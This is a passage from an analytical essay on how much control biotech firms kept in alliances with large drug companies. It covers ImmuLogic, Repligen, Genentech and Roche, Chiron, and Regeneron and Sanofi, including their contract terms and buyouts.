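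ImmuLogic's contract could not prevent its partner from changing hands. The German company Hoechst bought Marion Merrell Dow in 1995 and never went ahead with a factory that the allies had planned in Ohio. The partner had the right to end the alliance alone on six months' notice, according to a later settlement (ImmuLogic, 1996), and Hoechst used this right in March 1996. BioWorld (1996) reported that ImmuLogic's shares fell 22% on the news but that the company regained all the rights to its drugs. One analyst linked the decision to Hoechst's general move away from such treatments, not to inside knowledge of the trials. Hoechst later paid ImmuLogic $7 million to settle the companies' remaining obligations.

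By the tests used here, ImmuLogic was still autonomous when it closed, but its independence had not made its drugs successful. In April 1996 it reported that its cat allergy treatment had worked at only one of four dosing regimes, and its ragweed treatment also gave disappointing results. The firm eventually closed with about $40 million in cash. Welch reports that its managers had reviewed about 70 companies as candidates for a merger or purchase before choosing to return the money to shareholders.

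### Repligen keeps manufacturing, then gives it up

In May 1992 Repligen, also in Massachusetts, agreed to develop antibody drugs against inflammation with Eli Lilly, a much larger company. Repligen had about $33 million in cash, in 1995 dollars. Lilly bought only about 2% of Repligen's shares, as Bernstein reported at the time, so the companies argued mainly about contract rights.

Repligen and Lilly both wanted to control the clinical trials, the marketing and the manufacturing, and they negotiated over these for a long time. Repligen received a great deal of control over the lead drug, which it knew best, but Lilly could review side projects closely. Lilly took over marketing, where it had far more experience. Repligen would keep control of manufacturing unless it ran into severe difficulties with regulators.

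In exchange, Repligen accepted a royalty of 5% of sales, lower than the companies had first envisaged. But it would also sell the drug to Lilly for about 15% of the final sales price, which it believed was more than the drug would cost to make. If production cost 10%, for example, Repligen would earn a 5% royalty and another 5% as a manufacturing profit. It had to share savings with Lilly only if the cost fell below 8%. The manufacturing profit could offset at least part of the reduction in the royalty, but Repligen would earn it only if it could afford to run a factory.

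Three years later it was struggling to do so. Repligen's *Form 10-Q* (1995) reported $11.6 million in cash and securities at the end of June 1995 and warned that the company might have to cut back or close without new funding. It had breached the terms of its equipment leases, some of which required at least $12 million in cash. In June, the partners also extended the alliance, and Lilly took over commercial manufacturing in exchange for higher royalties and further payments. Repligen's finance chief told Shrine that this was the expected direction for the collaboration. Perhaps it was, but in 1992 Repligen had accepted a lower royalty to keep manufacturing, and by 1995 it badly needed money.

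Lilly left in September, citing its research priorities. BioCentury's *Here today, gone tomorrow* (1995) quotes Repligen's finance chief as surprised, because Lilly had reviewed the programme only a few months earlier. Lilly, too, had the right to leave on six months' notice. It kept no claim on the technology, and the finance chief told Craig (1995) that Repligen was getting the programme back after Lilly had invested $30 million in it. But Repligen had already laid off half its staff, and a planned merger had failed in July. Repligen's *Form 10-K* (1996) reports about 15 staff in June 1996 and says the company was looking for money or a new partner to continue the programme. Repligen had kept ownership of the project under its contract but could no longer pay to develop it alone.

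### Cash, management or timing

The three contracts fit the statistical link between a biotech firm's finances and the control it keeps. ALZA had almost no money and gave up nearly everything, while ImmuLogic and Repligen had raised money and kept important rights. But three cases can't establish the size of the effect, and Lerner, who wrote them up for teaching, may have chosen them partly because the contrast is so clear.

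Poor management could also explain ALZA's terms. Lerner and Merges say that its leaders had shown little ability to direct research in the 1970s, so Ciba-Geigy may have seen little reason to leave decisions to them. Poor management may also have caused the cash shortage, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. ALZA did well after 1982 while its founder, Alejandro Zaffaroni, was still there, which is some evidence against the idea that its leaders were incapable. However, US regulators had approved its first two patches in 1981, when Ciba-Geigy still controlled the company, so Ciba-Geigy's money was partly responsible for the recovery. Stock analysts were still complaining in the 1990s that ALZA cared more about technology than about what would sell.

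Timing mattered at least as much for ImmuLogic, which could raise money first only because investors were buying biotech shares in 1991. ALZA could not have done the same in January 1978, however good its managers were. It would have had to raise money years earlier, before its products failed and investors lost confidence in its forecasts.

Repligen offers the best evidence that cash matters, because it bargained twice with Lilly over the same project. It kept control of manufacturing when it had $33 million and gave it up when it had $11.6 million and doubted its own survival. Differences between companies cannot explain that change. But the project was further along by 1995, and Lilly might have wanted manufacturing anyway. Lilly also had good reason not to depend on a factory whose owner might soon close, though that reason also came from Repligen's lack of cash.

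## Genentech and Roche, 1990 to 2009

Ciba-Geigy held 80% of ALZA's votes and tried to supervise its research closely. Roche, another Swiss drug company, bought 60% of the Californian biotech firm Genentech in 1990 but left the research to Genentech's managers for almost nineteen years. A contract kept Roche from taking over the board for the first nine years, and after that Roche could have done so at any time but chose not to. It bought the rest of Genentech in March 2009.

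### The 1990 purchase

Genentech was in far better shape than ALZA had been. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Drug Firm Buys Majority of Genentech Stock*, which covered the announcement in February 1990, reported that Genentech had revenue of about $400 million in 1989 and had just posted a quarterly profit. But its share price had fallen from more than $60 in 1987 to just over $20, mainly because Activase, a heart attack drug, had been slow to succeed. Robert Swanson, the founder, said Roche's money would let the company work without worrying about Wall Street's demands for high quarterly profits.

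Roche paid $492 million for about 22 million new shares, roughly $22 each, close to the market price. It also bought half of the existing shares at $36, a premium of 65%. This gave it some 66 million of 110 million shares for about $2.1 billion. Only the $492 million went to Genentech. The rest, three-quarters of the total, went to its shareholders and did not fund research.

The existing shareholders kept the other 44 million shares as a new class of stock, which Roche had an option to buy until the end of June 1995. Until then, Roche could raise its stake to 75% on the open market, but to go higher it had to buy all the remaining shares at once. Roche received two of the thirteen board seats. Its chairman, Fritz Gerber, told reporters that his company would be the last to kill Genentech's entrepreneurial spirit.

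### The governance agreement, clause by clause

Roche and Genentech signed a governance agreement in September 1990. Their *Amended and Restated Governance Agreement* (1995) kept the thirteen-member board and Roche's limit of two seats. It also required Roche to vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, except when it voted for its own nominees. If the others split 70 to 30 over a candidate, Roche's votes had to split 70 to 30 too. Without this rule, an owner with 60% of the votes could normally elect every director.

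Roche held two board seats and also had influence over nominations for the others. A three-person committee, with one member from Roche, proposed candidates for those seats and had to agree unanimously on anyone who was not already a director. Roche could therefore block a new director but could not install one. It was also entitled to a place on every other regular board committee.

Roche's two directors had to approve any purchase or sale of a business that made up 10% or more of Genentech's assets, revenue or net income. They also had to approve most share buybacks and, apart from employee plans, any share issue that would exceed 5% of the voting stock within two years. Genentech therefore could not bring in another large investor without Roche's consent. None of these approval rights covered the choice of research projects, the research budget or the appointment of scientists.

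Genentech also had to negotiate with Roche for three to six months before signing any material licence or marketing deal with another company. This was less restrictive than a right of first refusal, because Genentech could sign with the other company if the talks with Roche failed.

In return, Roche accepted a standstill. It could not raise its stake above 79.9% unless it used its option to buy the remaining shares, and it could not make a tender offer (an offer directly to shareholders) without the consent of most of the independent directors. It could not propose a merger before the end of June 1999 unless those directors found that Genentech's business had suffered a lasting and serious decline. Changes to the contract also needed their approval, so Roche could not use its influence over management to change the terms.

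### Callable and putable stock

In 1995 Roche had still not used its option to buy the rest of Genentech. The companies extended the option to June 1999 and, in exchange, gave the outside shareholders new stock that was both callable and putable. The call let Roche have Genentech redeem all of the stock at a price fixed in advance, using Roche's money, and the put let holders require Roche to buy their shares at another fixed price during a set period.

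Suppose the call price is a hypothetical $80 and the put price a hypothetical $60. If Genentech does well and its shares would otherwise be worth $100, Roche uses its call to buy them at $80 and gains $20 a share. If Genentech does badly and its shares would otherwise be worth $40, the holders use their put to sell to Roche at $60. The options limit outside shareholders' gains and losses, and Roche is likely to end up owning the company in either case. Genentech's managers therefore made a full purchase more likely by producing good results.

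The contract's limits on Roche were also temporary. Once the period for selling had passed and Roche had met its obligations, it could ask for a share of the independent seats in proportion to its votes. On a board of thirteen, with two seats for Roche and two for Genentech's officers, there would be nine independent seats. As a 60% owner, Roche would get 5.4 of them, which the contract rounded up to six, giving it eight of the thirteen seats. Roche could therefore have had a board majority in 1999 without buying another share.

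The 1995 deal also gave Roche an option to license the non-U.S. rights to every product that Genentech moved into clinical trials over the next ten years.

### The month of full ownership

In June 1999 Roche used its call right to buy all the Genentech stock it did not own, for about $3.8 billion, and was the sole shareholder for about a month. Genentech's *Schedule 14D-9* (2009) says that during that month Roche had Genentech adopt new bylaws, sign a new contract with its parent, and extend the licensing option from 2005 to 2015. Genentech wrote this document for its shareholders during a takeover fight, as a formal response to Roche's February 2009 tender offer, so it gives one side's view. But the terms it describes match the contracts.

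Between July 1999 and March 2000, Roche sold about 42% of Genentech back to the public for some $9.3 billion, more than twice what it had paid in June 1999, and kept a majority stake.

Genentech negotiated the earlier rules when it had outside shareholders to protect. Roche and Genentech's *Affiliation Agreement* (1999) replaced those rules and dates from the month when Roche controlled both companies.

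| Subject | 1995 agreement | 1999 agreement and bylaws |
|---|---|---|
| Roche's board seats | Two of 13 until mid-1999, then a proportional share on request | At least three, and a proportional share whenever Roche asked |
| Roche's votes for other directors | Cast in proportion to other shareholders' votes | No such limit in the agreement |
| Tender offer to shareholders | Needed the independent directors' consent | No consent needed |
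| Merger with Roche | Barred until mid-1999, with one exception | Allowed after a vote of outside shareholders, or at a price based on two banks' valuations |
| Large acquisitions, disposals and share issues | Roche's directors had to approve | Roche's directors had to approve |
| Changes to the agreement | Needed the independent directors' approval | Needed only the two companies' signatures |

The loss of the standstill mattered most in the end. Minority investors such as Sanofi in Regeneron and Gilead in Galapagos later accepted similar limits, but Roche, as Genentech's majority owner, faced none after 1999.

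The new contract also introduced the "governance notice", by which Roche could demand its proportional share of the board. Genentech had seven directors in 2008: three from Roche, the chief executive and three independents. Roche's 55.9% of the shares entitled it to 3.9 seats, which the bylaws rounded up to four, so a notice would have given it a majority. Until its new directors took office, the existing board needed Roche's consent for anything outside ordinary business, such as selling a division or signing a large deal with a rival.

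### Why Roche left the research alone

Genentech told its shareholders in 2009 that its own managers had run the company since 1990, including its strategy, product pipeline and daily operations. It said Roche had taken part in management only through its directors, who never numbered more than three. Genentech had an interest in making this claim during the takeover fight, but Roche had also promoted the relationship as a unique business model. *Genentech/Roche*, published in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet in July 2008, reported this.

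The contract can explain Genentech's independence only until 1999, while Roche could not choose most of the directors. There is no sign that Roche started to direct the research in the decade after those limits ended, as it should have if the contract had been the main thing holding it back.

A later contract directly protected research choices. In April 2004 Roche and Genentech (2004) agreed on a process for joint projects, run by a committee with three members from each side. Each company decided how much of its research to reveal to the other. If the committee could not agree, each company had the final say over the work its own scientists would do. ALZA had no such right against Ciba-Geigy. But Roche could appoint most of Genentech's directors and could presumably have had them change Genentech's position, so the clause protected Genentech only as long as Roche was willing to respect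 it.

Roche also had little to gain by choosing projects itself, because its licensing option let it watch Genentech's work and decide later. It could license a drug when Genentech first applied to test it in people, wait for the results of mid-stage trials, or, for a $10 million fee, wait until the first large final-stage trial had succeeded. When it licensed a drug, Roche repaid between half and three-quarters of the development costs, depending on the stage, and for most drugs paid a royalty of no more than 15% of sales. These terms let Roche leave Genentech's scientists to follow their own judgement and pay mostly for the projects that worked.

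Genentech's scientists also had a very good record. Genentech reported that products it had helped develop made up about 5% of Roche's drug sales in 1999 and more than 55% in 2008. Of the 42 final-stage trials in Roche's pipeline at the end of 2008, 33 involved molecules the two companies were working on together. Pink Sheet noted that Genentech's scientists were free to pursue their own projects and publish the results, which helped the company hire leading academics. Roche could have driven them away by interfering.

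Genentech did not need Roche's money. In 2008 it earned more than $3.4 billion on revenue of $13.4 billion. About 19% of that revenue came from Roche, but mostly as royalties and payments for finished products, which Roche could not easily withhold without hurting its own sales.

Genentech passed only one of the four tests, the one for choosing its own projects. Roche had first claim on the technology outside the United States, a veto over large share issues, and a right to negotiate before other partners did. Genentech had no way to leave. It kept control of its agenda for so long because Roche found the arrangement profitable, and no contract protected that control if Roche changed its mind.

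### How the arrangement ended

The dispute began with a small request in late 2007, when Genentech's shares were about 25% below their high for the year and Roche said it wanted to buy more. The 1999 contract already required Genentech to buy back stock when it issued new shares, so that Roche's percentage stayed above a minimum. Roche asked for that minimum to rise with each purchase it made, and offered nothing in return.

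In April 2008 Genentech's independent directors declined the change Roche wanted. They thought it was valuable to Roche and that Genentech should be paid for it. According to Genentech, a Roche representative then warned that there would be "consequences". By mid-May Roche was working with its advisers on a full purchase of Genentech.

On the night of July 20, Roche offered $89 a share, or $43.7 billion, for the 44% of Genentech it did not own. The offer was only 8.8% above the last market price. Genentech's board formed a special committee of its three independent directors: Charles Sanders, Herbert Boyer and Debra Reed. The full board promised not to approve a merger unless the committee recommended it.

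On August 13 the committee announced that the offer substantially undervalued the company. Sanders told Franz Humer, Roche's chairman, that the committee would be comfortable leaving the ownership as it was. Humer replied that this was not acceptable to Roche.

The two sides spent the autumn arguing over forecasts. Roche's bankers had relied on a long-range plan Genentech had prepared in 2007 to help set budgets. The committee considered it out of date and deliberately cautious. Over five years, Genentech's earnings per share had beaten 24 of the 25 projections in such plans, by 58% on average. Managers prepared a new forecast, and the committee's bankers used it to argue for a higher price. Managers also have reasons to be optimistic when someone is bidding for their company, so neither forecast was neutral.

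Roche's bankers acknowledged that two corrections, for investments and future tax rates, could add more than $5 a share, but Roche did not raise its offer. In December the committee said it would be willing to do a deal at $112 a share, and Roche made no counter-offer.

On January 30, 2009, Roche announced that it would make a tender offer directly to shareholders at a lower price of $86.50 a share. In its statement, reproduced in BioSpace's *Roche Goes Hostile, Cuts Genentech, Inc. Bid to $42 Billion*, Roche noted that the offer did not need approval from the committee or the board. Under the 1995 agreement, such an offer would have needed the independent directors' consent.

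The committee told shareholders to refuse Roche's offer, and on March 2 Genentech's managers presented their forecasts to investors in New York. Four days later Roche raised its offer to $93 a share. Sanders and Humer then settled on $95 by telephone, and the companies signed an agreement worth $46.8 billion on March 12.

### What the committee could change

The committee obtained $6 a share more for shareholders than Roche had first offered, or about $3 billion in total, although share prices had fallen sharply in the meantime. In July Humer had told Arthur Levinson, Genentech's chief executive, that a longer process would probably make the purchase cheaper for Roche, but Roche paid more.

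Genentech's *Amendment No. 5 to Schedule 14D-9* (2009) partly attributes Roche's final increase, from $93 to $95 a share, to the committee's decision to waive the valuation rules in the 1999 agreement. If outside shareholders did not vote for a merger, those rules required Roche to pay at least the average of two banks' valuations, which it could not know in advance. Shareholders were also suing in Delaware, and on March 10 the parties to the case agreed that the committee could choose the two banks and supervise their work. The waiver gave Roche certainty about the price, and the extra $2 a share was worth about $1 billion in total.

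Roche made the other $6.50 of the increase, from $86.50 to $93, before the price talks resumed. The offer was conditional on acceptance by holders of most of the outside shares, and Roche presumably raised it because it feared that too few would sell. The committee's advice to refuse probably added to that fear, but investors may have been reluctant anyway.

The committee no longer held to its asking price of $112 a share, which it described as a starting point for negotiation. It noted that the price would have come down to about $97 if it had followed the average fall in large biotech shares since December. It also thought that many shareholders might accept $93 without its approval. Results from a trial of the cancer drug Avastin in early-stage colon cancer were due in April, and good results could have made Genentech worth more. The trial failed, so shareholders who sold at $95 benefited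 from selling before the results.

The committee also had some influence over staff. In August 2008 it approved bonuses for executives who stayed, including $8.7 million for Levinson. Executives could also collect severance pay if a merger materially reduced their authority. The 1995 agreement had barred payments triggered by a Roche takeover. But the payments were tiny compared with the purchase price, and they compensated executives for losing authority rather than helping them keep it.

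The committee could not preserve the existing arrangement. No rival bidder could take control of Genentech, because Roche refused to sell its majority stake. The committee warned shareholders that even if they rejected the tender offer, Roche could use its governance notice to take over the board. Roche would then have owed the remaining shareholders legal duties that limited what it could take from the company, but those duties would not have given the scientists a right to choose their projects.

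The committee's task was to represent the shareholders other than Roche. It discussed research independence, partly because Humer kept raising the subject, but it had no mandate to refuse a good price in order to protect that independence.

### Did the expiring licences prompt the bid?

Roche's option on Genentech's new drugs was due to expire in October 2015. Some analysts quoted by Pink Sheet suggested that this prompted the bid, and the committee argued that full ownership would secure Roche's access to later drugs. Without the option, Roche risked paying much higher royalties. It paid up to 15% on most of Genentech's products under the option, but up to 22.5% on the cancer drug Herceptin, which it had licensed separately. When the committee's bankers brought up the value of the rights after 2015, Roche's bankers did not want to discuss it.

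Roche had already extended the same option by ten years in 1999, during the month when it was Genentech's only shareholder. It would have found it much harder to impose an extension on such favourable terms in 2008, when outside investors held 44% of the shares and could sue.

But the expiry was still seven years away, and it would have been gradual. Roche kept an option on any drug that Genentech had applied to test in people before the deadline. As long as it held at least 40% of the shares, it also kept its right to negotiate first. Roche therefore risked paying more for drugs that would reach the market in the 2020s, but it would not soon lose the products it already depended on. The committee also had a reason to stress the deadline, because the deadline supported a higher price.

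Several other explanations fit the July 2008 date better. Genentech's shares were relatively cheap, and the Avastin results could have made them more expensive. *Roche Gets Genentech for US$46.8 B* (Ahmed, 2009) emphasises the Avastin trial and the approaching end of Roche's own patents. Roche expected to save $750 million to $850 million a year by removing duplicate operations. Its first request, in late 2007, was for protection of a larger shareholding, which would not have extended the licences. The licences' expiry probably made a full purchase attractive at some point before 2015, but the directors' refusal in April is a more likely reason for the date.

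### Research after the purchase

When Roche announced its bid in July 2008, it promised to protect Genentech's research and said the South San Francisco site would become an independent centre for research and early development. Humer repeated the promise in private meetings with Levinson and Sanders. Investors were sceptical. Geoffrey Porges, an analyst at the broker Bernstein Research, wrote that Roche would have killed one of the industry's great research organisations.

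The final terms left Genentech in control of less than before. Roche and Genentech (2009) jointly announced that research and early development would operate as an independent centre within Roche, while late-stage development and manufacturing would join Roche's global operations. Genentech's scientists could still choose which molecules to pursue through early testing, but Roche would have much more say over which ones went into the large, expensive trials needed for approval. This substantially limits a scientist's choice of what to work on, even if nobody interferes in the laboratory.

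The promise was also hard for anyone outside Roche to enforce. Before the purchase, independent directors and outside shareholders could object to Roche's actions in public and in court, but afterwards Roche was Genentech's only owner.

Humer told analysts that keeping Genentech's culture separate would be decisive in retaining its best scientists, as the Los Angeles Times' *Roche to take over Genentech for $47 billion* reported. That was a practical reason to believe him. In its own history of the sale, Genentech admits that many influential and admired employees left and that others were angry or afraid, but concludes that Roche kept its commitment to the company's culture and identity. A subsidiary is unlikely to publish harsh criticism of its parent, so the admission about departures is more informative than the conclusion.

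The organisation chart is better evidence, since it shows that Roche ran Genentech's research unit, gRED, separately from its own, pRED, for more than a decade after the purchase. Of two scientists whom Pink Sheet had named as star recruits, Marc Tessier-Lavigne left in 2011 to lead Rockefeller University, while Richard Scheller ran gRED until the end of 2014. Tessier-Lavigne's departure is weak evidence about Roche, because a university presidency would tempt many scientists under any owner. Roche seems to have kept its promise formally for early research, but it is much harder to tell from outside how often it influenced particular projects through its control of later development.

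### Chiron and Novartis

Chiron, another Californian biotech firm, followed a similar path. Ciba-Geigy, ALZA's former parent, bought 49.9% of it in 1995 and became part of Novartis the following year. Chiron stayed on the stock market with its own management for another decade. In September 2005 Novartis offered $40 a share for the shares it did not own. The independent directors refused, then agreed to $45 in October. Novartis raised the price to $48 in April 2006, after several large shareholders objected.

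Chiron's directors and shareholders, like Genentech's, got more money but did not keep the company independent. Roche bought a partner that supplied more than half of its drug sales, whereas Chiron was recovering from a serious failure at its flu vaccine factory, whose licence British regulators had suspended in 2004. A company's success is therefore not the only reason a large shareholder buys the rest of it. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but in both the large shareholder waited for years and then bought the company at a time it chose.

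## Regeneron and Sanofi, 2007 to 2020

The French drug maker Sanofi financed antibody research at Regeneron, a company in Tarrytown, New York, from 2007 to 2017 and came to own about a fifth of Regeneron's shares. Sanofi stayed a minority owner under a contract that barred it from bidding for the company, whereas Roche owned most of Genentech and could bid freely for the rest after 1999. Sanofi sold nearly all its shares in 2020, and Regeneron is still independent.

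### The 2007 collaboration

Sanofi inherited its relationship with Regeneron from Aventis, a drug company that became part of Sanofi in 2004. The year before, Aventis had agreed to work with Regeneron on one cancer drug and bought a small stake in the company. Regeneron's *Complaint* (2024), which opened a later lawsuit between the partners, describes Sanofi at that time as one of the ten largest drug companies but one with little expertise in biologics, medicines made in living cells. Regeneron had a motive to stress how much Sanofi needed it, but the sums Sanofi paid support the claim.

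Under the November 2007 terms set out in Regeneron's *Form 8-K* (2007), Sanofi paid $85 million upfront and promised up to $475 million for research over five years. It also bought 12 million new shares at $26 each, or $312 million in total, which raised its stake from about 4% to 19%. All of this money went to Regeneron, whereas most of what Roche paid in 1990 went to Genentech's shareholders.

Regeneron led the research until an antibody was ready for trials in people. Sanofi then decided, separately for each antibody, whether to exercise its option. If it declined, Regeneron kept the drug and owed Sanofi a royalty on any sales. Unlike Ciba-Geigy at ALZA, Sanofi therefore could not end a project just by declining it, although Regeneron would have had to find the money for trials elsewhere.

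If Sanofi opted in, it paid the development costs first, and Regeneron had to repay half of them out of its share of future profits. Suppose Sanofi spent $1 billion on five drugs and only one succeeded. Regeneron would owe $500 million, including half the cost of the four failures, but it would pay only as the successful drug earned profits. If all five failed, it would owe nothing. Regeneron could thus keep a large share of its drugs without having the cash to develop them. In the Aghion–Tirole model, that lack of cash is the main obstacle for a poor research firm.

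The companies split profits equally in the United States. Elsewhere, Sanofi's share started at 65% and fell to 55% as sales grew. Sanofi led the selling, but Regeneron had the right to promote the drugs alongside it. Regeneron could also earn up to $250 million in milestone payments on foreign sales. Either company could drop a product on twelve months' notice, and the other would keep the exclusive rights. This was the opposite of a reversion right, since Sanofi would have lost the technology by leaving.

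### Who chose the targets

In November 2009 the partners extended the research programme to the end of 2017. Regeneron announced that Sanofi was raising its annual funding from $100 million to $160 million, for a total of up to $1.28 billion over the eight years from 2010. The partners hoped to move four or five antibodies a year into clinical trials.

Aventis and Regeneron's *Amended and Restated Discovery and Preclinical Development Agreement* (2009) explains how they picked targets, the molecules in the body that an antibody is meant to bind. A joint research committee met each January to fill the empty places on a list of targets. The companies took turns choosing, starting with Sanofi, until Sanofi had made as many choices as it wanted or had reached a limit. Regeneron then filled the remaining places. Sanofi could also strike out some of Regeneron's choices, but the public copy of the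 contract omits the conditions for doing so and the size of the list, so the strength of this veto is hard to judge.

Sanofi had real influence over what Regeneron worked on, but much less over how it did the work. Once the committee had settled the list and ranked the targets, Regeneron had sole responsibility for the research. It decided which programmes to start or stop and how to divide staff between them, though it could not neglect the targets Sanofi had chosen. For most of the programme, it also did not have to tell Sanofi about a new target it was investigating until that target joined the list.

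In return, Regeneron agreed not to discover, develop or sell antibodies outside the alliance, alone or with anyone else, until the end of 2017, with certain exceptions. This exclusivity covered Regeneron's main technology, so it was broader than Septerna's, which covers only the targets it agreed with Novo. If Sanofi had used its right to end the research agreement early, the exclusivity would have ended too, so Sanofi could not stop paying and still keep Regeneron from working with others.

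The exclusivity applied to antibodies, so it did not cover Eylea, an eye drug of a different type. Regeneron sold Eylea itself in the United States and had licensed the rights in other countries to the German company Bayer. Sanofi had held rights to the molecule through the Aventis deal but gave up those for uses in the eye in early 2005.

### The investor agreement

The companies put Sanofi's rights as a shareholder in a separate investor agreement, which they signed in December 2007 and replaced in January 2014. Regeneron's *Form 8-K* (2014) includes the full text of the later version.

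| Subject | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stake Sanofi could hold | 25%, rising to 30% after four years | 30% |
| How Sanofi had to vote | As Regeneron's board recommended, or in proportion to other shareholders | As the board recommended |
| When Sanofi could sell | Not for five years, then under limits | Not before 20 December 2020 without the board's approval, then under limits |
| Sanofi's right to name a director | None | One independent director once its stake reached 20% |

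Besides capping Sanofi's stake, the standstill barred it from nominating directors without approval from Regeneron's board, campaigning against the board's recommendations or supporting another company's bid. Sanofi also could not ask the board in writing to waive these limits.

The standstill also had an unusual end date, five years after the two companies' collaborations ended. The main collaboration continues as long as either company is developing or selling a drug from it, so a successful drug prolonged the standstill. Roche's promise not to propose a merger with Genentech, by contrast, had a fixed end date.

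Sanofi negotiated some exceptions. The standstill would lapse if Regeneron's board recommended a takeover bid or if Regeneron agreed to sell itself to another company, so Sanofi could join an auction for Regeneron but not start one. The standstill would also lapse if Regeneron issued shares that gave a new investor more than 10% of the votes without imposing similar limits on that investor.

The voting commitment went further than Roche's proportional voting at Genentech. From 2014, Sanofi had to cast all its votes in director elections for the candidates Regeneron's board supported. Regeneron could also demand a proxy to cast those votes itself. Sanofi could vote freely on a few matters, such as closing the company or very large share issues. On a takeover, it could choose to mirror the other shareholders' votes.

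A commitment like this protects all sitting directors, including those doing a bad job. Other shareholders would have had to outvote both Sanofi and the founders to remove Regeneron's directors.

Regeneron had an easy way to enforce the agreement. It could terminate the antibody collaboration at once if Sanofi broke the rules on buying, selling or voting Regeneron shares, except for trivial or accidental breaches of the standstill. If Sanofi had made a hostile move, it could presumably have lost its position in the drugs that made Regeneron worth buying.

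Even the director's seat gave Sanofi little control. The two companies had to agree on the first nominee, who could not be a current or former Sanofi director, employee or paid consultant. The nominee also had to sign a resignation letter in advance, which Regeneron could accept if Sanofi's stake fell too far. Sanofi may have wanted the seat partly for accounting reasons. In the same agreement, Regeneron promised information that would help Sanofi use the equity method, in which an investor reports a share of another company's profits as its own. That method normally requires significant influence over the other company, and a 20% stake with a board seat is the usual evidence of such influence.

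### Founder shares

Regeneron also has two classes of shares. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and Class A shares, which date from before the company went public in 1991, carry ten. Leonard Schleifer, who founded Regeneron in 1988 and still runs it, holds most of the Class A stock. Companies use such shares so that founders can sell most of the equity while giving up a smaller proportion of the votes.

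In April 2020 Regeneron had 110.7 million ordinary shares and about 1.85 million Class A shares. The Class A holders had 14% of the votes (18.5 million of roughly 129 million) with less than 2% of the stock. Their voting power was greater in 2007, probably about a fifth of the votes, because Regeneron had issued fewer ordinary shares by then.

Class A shares alone therefore never gave the founders control. Sanofi's shares carried about 18% of the votes in 2020, so in an election the board could count on more votes from Sanofi, under its contract, than from the founders' Class A shares. Together the two blocks carried about 32% of the votes. Regeneron's directors also served staggered terms, so an outsider could not have replaced the whole board at one meeting.

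### How Sanofi sold its stake

The discovery agreement expired at the end of 2017. Sanofi had an option to extend some of the work for up to three years but let the programme end. Regeneron could then develop new antibodies alone or with other partners, while the companies continued to share the drugs Sanofi had already licensed.

Regeneron and Sanofi kept adjusting the terms of ownership. For example, Regeneron's *Limited Waiver and Amendment of Investor Agreement* (January 2018) changed the investor agreement and two collaboration agreements in a single letter. Because the companies could trade concessions on shares for concessions on research, the two sets of terms are hard to judge separately.

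In May 2020 Sanofi owned 23.2 million Regeneron shares, or 20.6% of the company, and the share price had risen 57% in six months, according to Fortune (2020). Sanofi decided to sell, but it needed the approval of Regeneron's board because the ban on sales still had seven months to run.

Regeneron (2020) reported the final figures on 29 May. Sanofi sold 13.0 million Regeneron shares to the public at $515 each, for about $6.7 billion. Regeneron bought another 9.8 million directly from Sanofi at $509.85 each, for $5 billion. Sanofi kept 400,000. Regeneron used $3.5 billion of its own cash for the purchase and borrowed the other $1.5 billion from Goldman Sachs.

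Regeneron bought back two-fifths of the stake, which kept those shares away from any new large investor. The investor agreement also required the banks running the public sale to spread the shares widely and try to prevent any buyer from reaching 5%. Regeneron paid about a tenth less than the last market price before the sale and, unlike ALZA, did not have to give up royalties or licences in the buyback.

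Sanofi lost its right to a director when the sale closed, but the standstill and the limits on selling stayed in force, according to the letter agreement that CapEdge reproduces. Sanofi's voting commitment also ended, because it applied only while Sanofi held at least 5% of the votes. By removing its largest partner as a major shareholder, Regeneron's board therefore lost a bloc of reliable votes.

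### What Sanofi gained

Sanofi accepted tight limits on its control but earned a great deal from the alliance. *Drugmaker Sanofi to raise over $11 billion via sale of Regeneron shares* (Kar-Gupta, 2020) put the proceeds of the share sale at about $11.7 billion if the banks took up their full allotment, which they did. The 12 million shares that Sanofi bought for $312 million in 2007 were worth about $6.2 billion at the sale price, roughly twenty times what it paid. It presumably paid more per share for those it bought later.

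By then the collaboration had also produced five approved medicines. The most important was Dupixent, an antibody for eczema, asthma and other inflammatory diseases. Its US sales grew from $776 million in 2018 to $8.8 billion in 2023. Sanofi receives half of the profits in the US and more than half elsewhere. Regeneron is repaying its part of the development costs from its share of the profits.

For ten years Sanofi also had first choice of almost everything that Regeneron's antibody technology produced, and it could wait to choose until each candidate was ready for human trials. These terms were attractive for a company that wanted new drugs and didn't need to run the laboratory. They would appeal less to a funder that expected the research to fail without its supervision, or that wanted to protect its own products from competition by the junior partner.

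### The Dupixent dispute and the 2026 deal

Regeneron was much weaker in sales than in research. Sanofi negotiates Dupixent's prices with pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage drug coverage for US health insurers. Regeneron pays half the cost of any discount through its share of the profits. The collaboration contract gives Regeneron "full access to material information" about sales and the right to audit Sanofi's books. The contract also forbids Sanofi to put Dupixent at a disadvantage to help its other drugs.

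In November 2024 Regeneron sued Sanofi for withholding the pricing contracts. Regeneron alleged that a partial audit had already found that it was owed a significant sum, and that it could not tell whether Sanofi was using discounts on Dupixent to promote other products. Sanofi had objected that the contracts also covered its other drugs. Regeneron proposed separate contracts for Dupixent in future, but says Sanofi refused. Sanofi told Westfair Online that it was fully complying with the agreement.

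Unlike many of the junior partners Robinson and Stuart studied, Regeneron had explicit rights to check its partner's conduct, but it still went to court to enforce them. A junior partner that controls its own research can therefore still depend on information from the partner that sells the resulting products.

The companies settled the case in October 2026 as part of a larger deal. 24matins' *Sanofi et Regeneron élargissent leur Alliance mondiale avec plusieurs anticorps immunologiques* (2026), which carries their joint announcement, gives no details of the settlement, so it is unclear whether Regeneron will see the contracts. Sanofi agreed to pay $1 billion upfront and up to $7 billion in milestones for a share of four new antibodies that Regeneron invented. The partners will split costs and profits equally worldwide. Regeneron will lead research and development, Sanofi will lead sales,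 and the profit split for Dupixent will stay the same.

Regeneron's terms are clearly better than in 2007, when Sanofi took more than half of foreign profits. This time Regeneron also receives an option on a Sanofi drug, lunsekimig, which it can use after late-stage trials in a lung disease. The terms are better partly because Regeneron had already invented these antibodies and begun testing one in people, whereas most of the antibodies in the 2007 deal did not yet exist. Sanofi also has more reason to want a deal, because Dupixent loses patent protection in 2031. Analysts quoted in KSL's *Sanofi expands Regeneron partnership with up to $8 billion deal* noted that Sanofi's previous chief executive had tried and failed to expand the partnership. *Sanofi, Regeneron broaden alliance to find their next Dupixent* (Bell, 2026) reports that the new antibodies act on the same group of proteins as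 Dupixent.

### Why Regeneron stayed independent

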